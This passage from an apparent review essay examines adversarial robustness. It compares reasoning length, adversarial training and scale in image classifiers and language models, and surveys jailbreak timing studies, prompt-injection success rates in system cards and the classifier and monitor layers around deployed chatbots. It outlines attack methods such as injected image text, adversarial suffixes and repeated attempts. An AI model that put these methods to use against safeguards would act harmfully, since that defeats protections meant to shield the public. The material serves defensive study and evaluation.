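Longer reasoning doesn't help against every kind of attack, so robustness can't depend only on whether the defender uses more compute than the attacker. It did little for o1 against altered pictures or reworded requests, and it made Qwen-Flash less robust. Attackers can also overcome the extra reasoning by trying repeatedly. Ten attempts on GPT-5.6-Terra at high effort succeeded more than twice as often as one attempt at low effort. The defender has to run the longer reasoning on every request, including harmless ones, while adversarial training is done once. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't reliably make attacks impractical, as a longer encryption key does, except perhaps on tasks as clear as the arithmetic problems, where attack success rates fell to almost zero.

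A second possibility is that reasoning gives a model more chances to notice an attack. The transcript in which o1 rejected the answer 42 fits this explanation. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) fits it too. It studies models that replace written reasoning with a few internal states, and concludes that they don't automatically keep the benefit of longer reasoning, in which later steps can override an early misleading signal.

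Noticing an attack helps only if the model then follows the right instructions. Zaremba and colleagues say that for a model to respond safely, it has to tell instructions apart from other text, a clear policy has to exist, and the model has to know that policy and apply it to unfamiliar cases. They claim that longer reasoning helps only with applying the policy. Their mathematics prompts stated the rule outright, and so did the prompts of Wu and colleagues, who attribute most of the improvement against prompt injection to that explicit instruction. The gains therefore show that reasoning helps a model carry out a check it already has reason to make, but not that reasoning makes a model inclined to check.

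Without that disposition, more reasoning can help the attacker, as the results for Qwen-Flash suggest. Models can also give in to pressure after reasoning at length. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, repeatedly pressured nine reasoning models over several turns of conversation. Most did better than ordinary chat models, but self-doubt and social conformity accounted for half of the failures. Those failures seem to come more from a weak disposition to hold a position than from an inability to work out the answer.

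Telling a model to check is also not enough if it can't process the attacked input properly. McDonald and colleagues gave models a picture containing text that told them to insult the user and stop answering, then altered the pixels to make them obey. As a defense, they told the models to ignore text in the picture and gave them the start of a suitable answer. This made the attack much harder against the model with the most adversarial training, made little difference for the one with a little, and failed to protect the one with none.

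## Adversarial training and scale in image classifiers

Longer reasoning helped the models tested by McDonald and colleagues most when they had first been adversarially trained. Model size and data may likewise add little robustness on their own but much more when developers also train for it. Image classifiers are the best place to check this, because their threat models are precise and researchers have run the same tests on them for years. The results mostly support the idea. When developers train classifiers on attacks, more parameters and more data raise robust accuracy, but the gains are expensive and partly limited to the kind of attack used in training.

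### What a training step costs

Most adversarial training for images uses the multi-step attack described at the start, which researchers call projected gradient descent (PGD). It begins with a small random change $d$ to the picture, and each step updates that change:

$$d \leftarrow \mathrm{trim}\big(d + a \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss, and $a$ is how much each pixel value changes per step. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. A pixel value can cross the whole allowed range in eight steps, so ten are enough to reverse a bad start.

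They trained with a loss called TRADES, which adds two terms:

$$L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{d \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(x+d)\big)$$

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered pictures. The second uses KL, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, to penalise any difference between the model's outputs before and after the attack. A larger $\beta$ (the paper uses 5) puts more weight on robustness.

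The attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. An ordinary step takes about as much as running the network three times, once to get an answer and the equivalent of twice more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Each attack step takes the equivalent of about two runs, because it needs the gradient only for the picture. Ten attack steps and one run on the unaltered picture take 21 runs, and the final update, which uses both versions of the picture, takes six, for a total of 27 instead of three.

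Developers can avoid most of this computation by training against a single-step attack, but the network may learn to resist only that attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that networks trained this way scored 84.9% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 0% under a strong attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a safeguard that prevented this collapse in all four runs and gave a robust accuracy of 50.5% on a small network. A multi-step method still did better but used several times as much computation.

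### Checking the result

Weak tests can make a fragile network look robust. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained a network on a mixture of unaltered pictures and pictures altered by a five-step attack. Its accuracy was 41.5% against a ten-step attack, 17.6% against 20 steps and 0% against 500. A network trained only on attacked pictures, using a 30-step attack, had an accuracy of 52.5% against ten steps and 39.2% against 2,000, with hardly any decline after 500.

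Most researchers therefore use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are improved versions of PGD, one looks for the smallest change that fools the network, and one searches at random without using the network's parameters. A picture counts towards the network's accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks networks by this accuracy and excludes defences that merely obstruct the attacker's gradient calculations.

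### The CIFAR-10 record

The network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 had a robust accuracy of about 44% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The record had reached 71% by 2023, and Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 73.7% in 2024. In July 2026, the top network on RobustBench scored 75.3% (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). That network dates from 2024 and has the same design as Bartoldson and colleagues' network, with an extra processing step added after training. RobustBench listed nothing newer, perhaps because researchers have moved on to other problems rather than because 75% is close to a limit.

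Much of the gain came from larger networks and more images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers used image generators to produce more. The 2023 record used up to 50 million of these synthetic images, and the network that scored 73.7% trained on 300 million. The theorem on data by Schmidt and colleagues suggests that robustness needs far more examples than ordinary accuracy does.

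### Deeper networks and web-scale data

Xie and Yuille increased the depth of a network adversarially trained on ImageNet from 152 layers to 638, which raised its robust accuracy from 42.2% to 46.7%. Robust accuracy was still rising at the largest size. With standard training, clean accuracy had almost stopped improving at 200 layers. Their attacker could make large changes, up to 16/255 per pixel value, but had to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class, so these figures are not comparable with those on RobustBench.

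In the largest experiment, called AdvXL, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained networks on more than a billion pictures from the web (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*). To reduce computation, they did most of the training on shrunken pictures with attacks of only one or two steps, then finished with a short period of full-sized pictures and three-step attacks. As in CLIP, the networks learned to match pictures with their captions.

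The table shows three sizes of the same design. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a 20-step attack with a budget of 4/255, the usual budget for ImageNet.

| Network | Training pictures | Computation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | ImageNet (1.3 million) | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Large | ImageNet | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Huge | ImageNet | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| Large | 13 million more | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
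| Huge | 13 million more, longer training | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| Large | 400 million more, longer training | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Huge | 1.3 billion more, longer training | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Increasing network size alone soon brought little benefit. When trained only on ImageNet images, the Huge network used more than three times the computation of the Large one but gained just 0.2 points of robust accuracy over it. Training the Large network on more varied images added 1.4 points without extra computation.

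More data also narrowed the gap between clean and robust accuracy, which FAR.AI's essay proposed tracking. The gap was 20.5 points for the Base network and 21.6 for the Huge network trained on the same images, but 15.1 for the Huge network trained on the most data. In the three CLIP models described earlier, which had no adversarial training, the gap widened with size. The narrowing is the clearest evidence that robustness can grow faster than ordinary accuracy once developers train for it.

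An even larger AdvXL network, with a billion parameters, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The previous best was 59.6%, from a network trained with about a twelfth of the computation. RobustBench's top ImageNet entry in Bunzel's survey scored 62.1%, so the leaderboard understates what adversarial training has achieved.

Extra data does not automatically help. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* that earlier attempts to use synthetic images on ImageNet brought only limited improvements. They found that the loss could start to oscillate during training, after which the network overfitted to the attacks it was training on.

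### Two scaling laws

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, reached a much gloomier conclusion about computation. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the size, the loss, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether the data included a million synthetic pictures. They then divided the runs into 19 ranges of computation, took the best network in each, and fitted a curve:

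$$\text{robust accuracy} \propto C^{\,0.01}$$

With an exponent of 0.01, increasing the computation $C$ tenfold raises robust accuracy from 60% to only 61.4%, and reaching 70% takes about five million times the original computation. Debenedetti and colleagues contrast this with the much faster growth that earlier work found for standard training.

The forecast is uncertain, partly because the published exponent is rounded. An exponent of 0.014 would round to the same figure, but reaching 70% would then take about 60,000 times the computation instead of five million times. The curve also describes only one set of recipes. By a rough calculation, Bartoldson and colleagues' record network used about 30 times as much computation as the most compute-intensive recipe in this study, which had scored 59.9%. The curve predicts a score of about 62% for that much computation, but the record network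 scored 73.7%.

The main difference was probably data, since the record network was trained on 300 times as many synthetic images. Debenedetti and colleagues had noticed that networks with extra data benefited more from scale. Their implementation of the recipe also reached only 59.9%, while the original had reportedly reached 63.6%.

Bartoldson and colleagues took data into account explicitly. They predicted the loss under attack from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training pictures $D$:

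$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow, while $E$ remains however large both become. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in TRADES.) The formula accounts for the quality of synthetic images with a score $q$, which measures how much they differ statistically from real ones. A perfect generator would score 0, and the best one used scored 1.65. $E$ is multiplied by $(1+q)^{0.16}$ and $B$ by $(1+q)^{-0.28}$, so poor images raise the floor $E$ and reduce the gain from adding more of them.

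They fitted the formula in stages:

1. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on five amounts of data from their best generator. These 40 runs gave $A = 6.69$, $B = 9.89$, $E = 0.48$, $\alpha = 0.24$ and $\beta = 0.23$.
2. They held those values fixed and used data from three settings of another generator to find the two exponents for quality.
3. They checked the predictions on two datasets that they had left out of the fitting.
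4. They converted loss to accuracy with a straight line, $1.26 - 0.75L$, which fitted their networks closely.

The formula can be used to estimate what limits the record network, which has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats.

| Source of loss | Loss | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Limited network size | 0.059 | 4 points |
| Limited number of pictures | 0.075 | 6 points |
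| Imperfect synthetic pictures | 0.081 | 6 points |
| What remains in any case ($E$) | 0.480 | 10 points |

These add up to a loss of about 0.695 and a predicted accuracy of 73.7%, which matches the measured accuracy. The match is partly luck, because the formula predicts accuracy under a slightly weaker attack and the network also trained on some real pictures.

The formula predicts a plateau of about 90% even with unlimited network size and perfect data, and about 84% if the images are only as good as the best generator's. Halving the first two losses gains five points but takes about 18 times as many parameters and 20 times as many images, and therefore over 360 times the computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to 90% would take about $10^{30}$ operations, about 700 million times what the record network used. That would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading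 chips of 2024.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The formula worked well near the range of the data it was fitted to. According to the formula, the previous record network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.6%.

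The figure of $10^{30}$ operations deserves much less confidence. The largest of the 40 runs used about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$, so the forecast extrapolates to about four billion times as much compute. It also assumes a perfect generator, which nobody has. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted the results in two other ways. For $10^{25}$ operations and one of their better generators, the three methods predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63, which the straight line converts to accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%. The method that predicts 88% has no built-in plateau, while the other two have plateaus at about 90% and 87%.

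A plateau below 100% is still plausible because people can no longer recognise the original object in some attacked pictures either.

The law also assumes that methods stay the same. The processing step behind the current record raised the best score by 1.6 points without a larger network. By the formula, scaling alone would have needed roughly four times the computation for the same gain. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress depends on better algorithms and designs as well as scale. They tested only one type of network on one dataset of tiny images, and AdvXL's results on ImageNet showed no sign of levelling off.

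### The price in clean accuracy

Bunzel compared RobustBench's adversarially trained networks with standard networks of the same or a similar design. At the usual perturbation budgets, the robust networks were less accurate on unaltered images by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 the gap was 17.5 points, or 14.0 when Bunzel counted only exact matches in design.

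The gap in clean accuracy between robust and standard networks has narrowed over time. Robust ImageNet networks published in 2019 had an average clean accuracy of 62.6%, 25 points below the best standard network that year. By 2024 their average was 77.4%, about 14 points below the best. AdvXL's largest network reached 83.9%, slightly above the median of 82.6% for standard networks on the leaderboard that Bunzel used, although few of those were probably trained on a billion images.

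Xie and Yuille's results suggest that the loss comes from how networks rescale their internal values. Many networks do this using averages taken over the training pictures, and attacked pictures produce different averages from unaltered ones. Xie and Yuille gave one network two sets of rescaling values, one for each kind of picture, and left the rest of the network shared. With the set for unaltered pictures, its clean accuracy was 79.3%, slightly above a standard network's 78.9%. With the other set, its robust accuracy was 38.3%, close to the 39.2% of a network trained only on attacked pictures. The same learned features can therefore support both clean and robust accuracy, but when the network is in use, the right set for a given picture isn't known in advance.

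Xie and Yuille took a network trained only on attacked pictures and readjusted just its rescaling for unaltered ones, which raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. When they readjusted the rescaling of a standard network for attacked pictures, its robust accuracy stayed at 0%. This supports the view that the training objective matters, since ordinary training did not produce features that could be made robust afterwards.

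### Attacks outside the training

The networks above were trained against attackers who may change every pixel value slightly, but an attacker might instead change a few pixels a lot. Wang and colleagues tested AdvXL under two other limits, the first on the square root of the sum of squared changes and the second on the sum of the absolute changes. The second limit allows an attacker to turn 75 pixel values from black to white. The largest network, which was not trained for either limit, scored 70.4% under the first and 46.7% under the second. The best earlier networks trained for the usual limit had scored 56.2% and 33.8%. Scale therefore improved robustness to some attacks that the training did not include.

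Protection against more extreme changes is much weaker. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) attacked CIFAR-10 networks by changing 20 of a picture's 1,024 pixels by any amount. Under the strongest attacks, accuracy fell below 10% for networks trained against either small changes to every pixel or a small total change, while a network trained on attacks that alter few pixels kept about 32%. All these networks were far smaller than AdvXL's largest, so a larger one might resist these attacks better.

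## Adversarial training and safeguards in language models

Language models are harder to defend than image classifiers because an attacker can write anything, and no perturbation budget limits the inputs that a defender has to cover. In the closest match to the image experiments, Howe and colleagues took the Pythia and Qwen2.5 classifiers they had tested without protection and trained them against attacks. The evidence about commercial chatbots comes from developers and outside testers, who can rarely change one factor at a time.

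### Training text classifiers against attacks

Each round of adversarial training had three steps:

1. The researchers attacked the current model on 200 examples and added the results to a growing pool.
2. They drew 1,000 training examples from the pool and from ordinary data. Attacked examples made up at most 80% of these, and the selection favoured recent attacks and attacks that had worked well.
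3. They trained the model on the 1,000 examples and saved a copy for testing.

The attacks ran for about 8 steps in the early rounds and 64 in the last. If the number of steps had stayed fixed, the model would soon have resisted nearly every attack and learned little from more training.

As described earlier, five rounds of adversarial training cut attack success from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. The protection also held against attacks of 128 steps, twice as many as the longest in training. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas robust image classifiers tend to lose several points. This may be because the fragile features of an image help with classification, while a string of odd tokens contains nothing useful for the task.

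Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and therefore fewer examples, but more computation. With the same number of attack steps, a round for the largest Pythia classifier takes about 1,500 times as much computation as one for the smallest. Even if the largest model learned in one round what the smallest learned in 60, it would use 25 times as much computation.

Comparing models by training round also favors the larger ones, because the attacks in their training strengthened faster. By the fifth round, the largest model was training against 64-step attacks and the smallest against attacks of about 13 steps. This harder training may explain some of the larger models' apparent speed.

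### Attacks that the training did not cover

A developer doesn't know in advance which attacks a model will face. Howe and colleagues therefore trained models against one attack and tested them against others.

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest attack, string at the end | Weaker attack, string at the end | Models of every size gained protection |
| Random strings at the end | Strongest attack, string at the end | Success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% for small models, with less benefit for large ones |
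| Strongest attack, string at the end | Same attack, string 90% of the way through the text | Large models kept most of their protection, while small ones gained it slowly or stopped gaining |
| Strongest attack, string at the end | Same attack, string at the start | No size was reliably protected |

Model size helped most when the string moved a short distance, though how much it helped depended on the task. On Spam, even the smallest models learned to resist the moved string, but on the harder Harmless task the smallest Qwen2.5 model did not. Howe and colleagues suggest that robustness to new threat models also improves with scale, and that more distant changes need larger models. The test with strings at the start only weakly supports the second claim, because they ran it just once for each model and no model of any size passed.

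Training on random strings helped small models more than large ones. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models learn a simple rule, such as treating any text with an unexpected ending as suspicious, and that large models need stronger attacks to learn from.

The failure at the start of the text also shows that the models learned something closer to the particular attack than to the general rule. A person who had learned to ignore nonsense at the end of an email would ignore it at the beginning too. Greater size only widened the range of positions where the training helped.

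### Hours to break a deployed system

UK AISI measures the safeguards of commercial systems by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a range of harmful requests. In the biological misuse comparison described earlier, jailbreaking one system took 10 minutes and used a publicly known weakness, while jailbreaking the other took more than seven hours and required a new method. UK AISI's testers have found a universal jailbreak for every system tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

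Progress has been much slower outside biological misuse. Davies, who leads this work at UK AISI, described one model that took about five hours to break on biological requests and about 10 minutes on other harmful ones. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. UK AISI also found that even within a protected category, a system might refuse some harmful requests and answer others without any jailbreak.

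Expert time is a rough measure, as Davies acknowledges. It depends on the skill and luck of one team, and a novice would probably take far longer. It also applies only to the first discovery, because anyone can reuse a published method in minutes. An answer that breaks a company's rules also may not be dangerous. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined one researcher's claimed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 and concluded that some outputs came from elsewhere and the rest contained only general, public information. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but UK AISI also cautions that its compliance figures don't measure whether an answer is accurate or usable by a novice.

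Davies thinks developers' effort has affected robustness more than models' intelligence has, although people once expected smarter models to understand a situation well enough to resist manipulation. A comparison within a single model supports this view better than the weak relationship between GPQA scores and robustness (R² = 0.097). Biology requests took about 30 times as long to unlock as another kind of request. The model's general intelligence was the same for both, so it can't explain the difference, but the developer had concentrated its defences on biology.

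Other factors may explain part of that contrast. UK AISI points out that some kinds of misuse resemble few harmless requests, which makes them easier to block without hurting ordinary users. The same effort may therefore protect better against biological misuse than against, say, fraud, where harmful and innocent requests often look alike.

UK AISI doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. The cost of building a model with a given level of ability falls quickly, so someone will eventually offer an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Good safeguards on the most capable systems can delay this and give governments and companies time to prepare. Davies expects attackers to keep improving as well, and thinks a solution is still a long way off.

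### What the effort consists of

Developers train the model itself, place other programs around it and repair the weaknesses that testers find.

The largest companies now use a training procedure similar to that of Howe and colleagues, but with a much stronger attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes an automated attacker called GPT-Red. It searches for malicious instructions that a model will follow, and OpenAI trains the model to resist them while still completing legitimate tasks. OpenAI also tests the model with attackers not used in training, to check that it can resist attacks unlike GPT-Red's.

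The programs around the model include classifiers, which may look for signs of misuse in the user's request, the model's reply or, as in a safeguard OpenAI added for GPT-5.6, the model's activations. OpenAI also looks for abuse after conversations end, and trained GPT-6 Astra to apply stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk.

Howe and colleagues tried a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text. Although the strings that attacks add often look like nonsense, one attack raised the average perplexity in only nine of 21 examples, and the highest perplexity of any short passage in only two. Perplexity also varied widely among ordinary examples, so any cut-off would have let many attacks through or blocked much harmless text.

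Developers can repair a failure only if someone finds it in time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's newest flagship before its release. With the outer classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening, although versions of GPT-6 Astra tested in the same way had refused. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. With the classifiers still off, the repaired model refused every request in the test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company also checked for old weaknesses by testing GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds.

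None of this works well for a model whose parameters anyone can download. Users can switch off the classifiers and cheaply train away the refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies. Removing dangerous material from the training data may give longer-lasting protection. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) cites a study in which this made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning dangerous biology as methods applied after training did. This approach keeps the model from learning a dangerous ability, whereas refusal training only changes when the model uses an ability it already has.

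### What safeguards cost

Stricter safeguards can also block honest users. Suppose that one request in 100,000 seeks help with a weapon, and that a classifier catches all of these but also wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000. It would block about 100 harmless requests for every dangerous one. It was acceptable for Redwood's injury classifier to reject a quarter of all harmless sentences because the language model wrote others, but a chatbot can't replace a user's request with a different one.

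Better training doesn't always keep a model from refusing harmless requests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in a set of coding tests much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both counts, handling harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones.

A developer can also apply different safeguards to different users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

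Separate monitors also take computation every time someone uses the model. OpenAI looks for signs that GPT-6 Astra itself is misbehaving in every external use that involves tools, and says this monitoring takes significant computation.

### Gains in the model and gains around it

The overall success rate of attacks on a company's system can fall because the model has changed, the programs around it have changed, or both. The table compares published results from 2026, given as either the share of attacks that succeeded or the share of test cases in which at least one attempt succeeded.

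| Test | Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that seek help with cyberattacks | 41% | 8.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol replaced by GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI's automated prompt injections | 3.77% | 0.21% | Earlier model replaced by GPT-6 Astra |
| Gray Swan's saved prompt injections, up to 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol replaced by GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on |
| Prompt injections against a coding agent | 2.09% | 0.41% | Claude Opus 4.8 replaced by Claude Fable 5 |
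| Prompt injections against an agent operating a computer, up to 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% | Safeguards added to Claude Opus 4.6 |

The first row comes from OpenAI, which credits new training techniques for the result, and the next two come from the GPT-6 Astra system card. Digital Applied (2026) took the fourth from Anthropic's June system card. The last row, reported by VentureBeat, best isolates the effect of the safeguards because the model stayed the same. They reduced successful attacks by about a quarter. If each attempt independently had the 17.8% chance of success given earlier, at least one of 200 would almost always succeed, so some test cases must have been much harder to break than others.

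The larger apparent gains from new models partly reflect the choice of attacks. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreaks to defeat earlier GPT models, and notes that this is why those models score poorly on it. Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks came from competitions held in the first months of 2026, before GPT-6 Astra's release, so nobody had designed them for its weaknesses. OpenAI's conversational tests are closer to a real attack, because the attacker can adjust its approach after each reply. GPT-6 Astra also did better than earlier models on these tests, against attackers quite different from those in its training.

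The success rate also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21% per attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The model's rate on Gray Swan's test was higher, at 8.5%, probably because the test used a selection of good attacks. Neither the 0.21% nor the 8.5% is the chance that a determined attacker will eventually succeed.

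How much each layer matters depends on the threat. In SecureBio's test, the early GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused on its own, but every version with full production safeguards refused every request. Users of the complete system would not have noticed the model's low refusal rate, but anyone who got past the classifiers would have met little resistance. However, SecureBio's requests tested only whether each layer covers a topic, not how well it withstands an attacker.

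### Whether scale multiplies targeted training

The *2026 Singapore Consensus*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls adversarial training against diverse attacks a "standard but flawed defense". Bengio and colleagues agree with UK AISI that people and programs can still consistently get round the safeguards of leading systems, although developers have greatly increased the effort this takes. Bengio and colleagues think secure systems may require both more scale and better algorithms. This view is compatible with the idea that scale does little by itself but makes targeted training more effective.

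Experiments by Howe and colleagues support a modest version of this. Larger models learned from fewer examples and performed better when the string moved slightly. But models of different sizes improved at similar rates during training, and larger models that started with an advantage kept it without increasing it, so part of their final lead existed before training.

Whether that counts as multiplying depends on how success is measured. Suppose that training cuts the odds of a successful attack tenfold at every model size. The success rate would fall from 90% to 47% against a small model and from 50% to 9% against a larger one. The gap between them would barely change, from 40 to 38 percentage points, but the ratio of the two rates would rise from 1.8 to about five. Someone who saw only the final success rates might conclude that training worked better on the larger model, even though it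 cut the odds by the same factor for both.

HARC, the method that links a model's recognition of harm to refusal, is a clearer example of multiplication. It helped the larger Llama model far more than the smaller one against requests disguised as programming tasks. The larger model apparently recognised harm that the smaller one missed, so the training had more recognition to link to refusal. This evidence comes from only one attack on two models.

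Comparing generations of commercial models can't settle the matter, because each generation brings new training methods as well as greater ability. Models of the same generation probably share more of their training. OpenAI tested three GPT-5.6 models in simulated workplaces where ambiguous instructions and complex permissions could lead to harmful mistakes. The models caused harm in 19.7%, 13.5% and 18.8% of cases, in order from the least to the most capable on a test of professional medical questions. The most capable was hardly safer than the least capable, while GPT-6 Astra, from the next generation, caused harm in only 3.4% of cases. These tests measure how carefully a model acts more than how well it resists an attacker, so they are only indirect evidence on this question.

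Anthropic's results are also mixed. Claude Fable 5 more than doubled Claude Opus 4.8's score on a hard coding test, according to Digital Applied. But Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5, and by extension Fable 5, is about as vulnerable to attacks on agents as Opus 4.8, even though Mythos 5 had the best result up to then on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

If scale multiplies the effect of targeted training, it would not make a model more robust when that training is missing. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra was highly capable in biology but rarely refused the requests in SecureBio's test.
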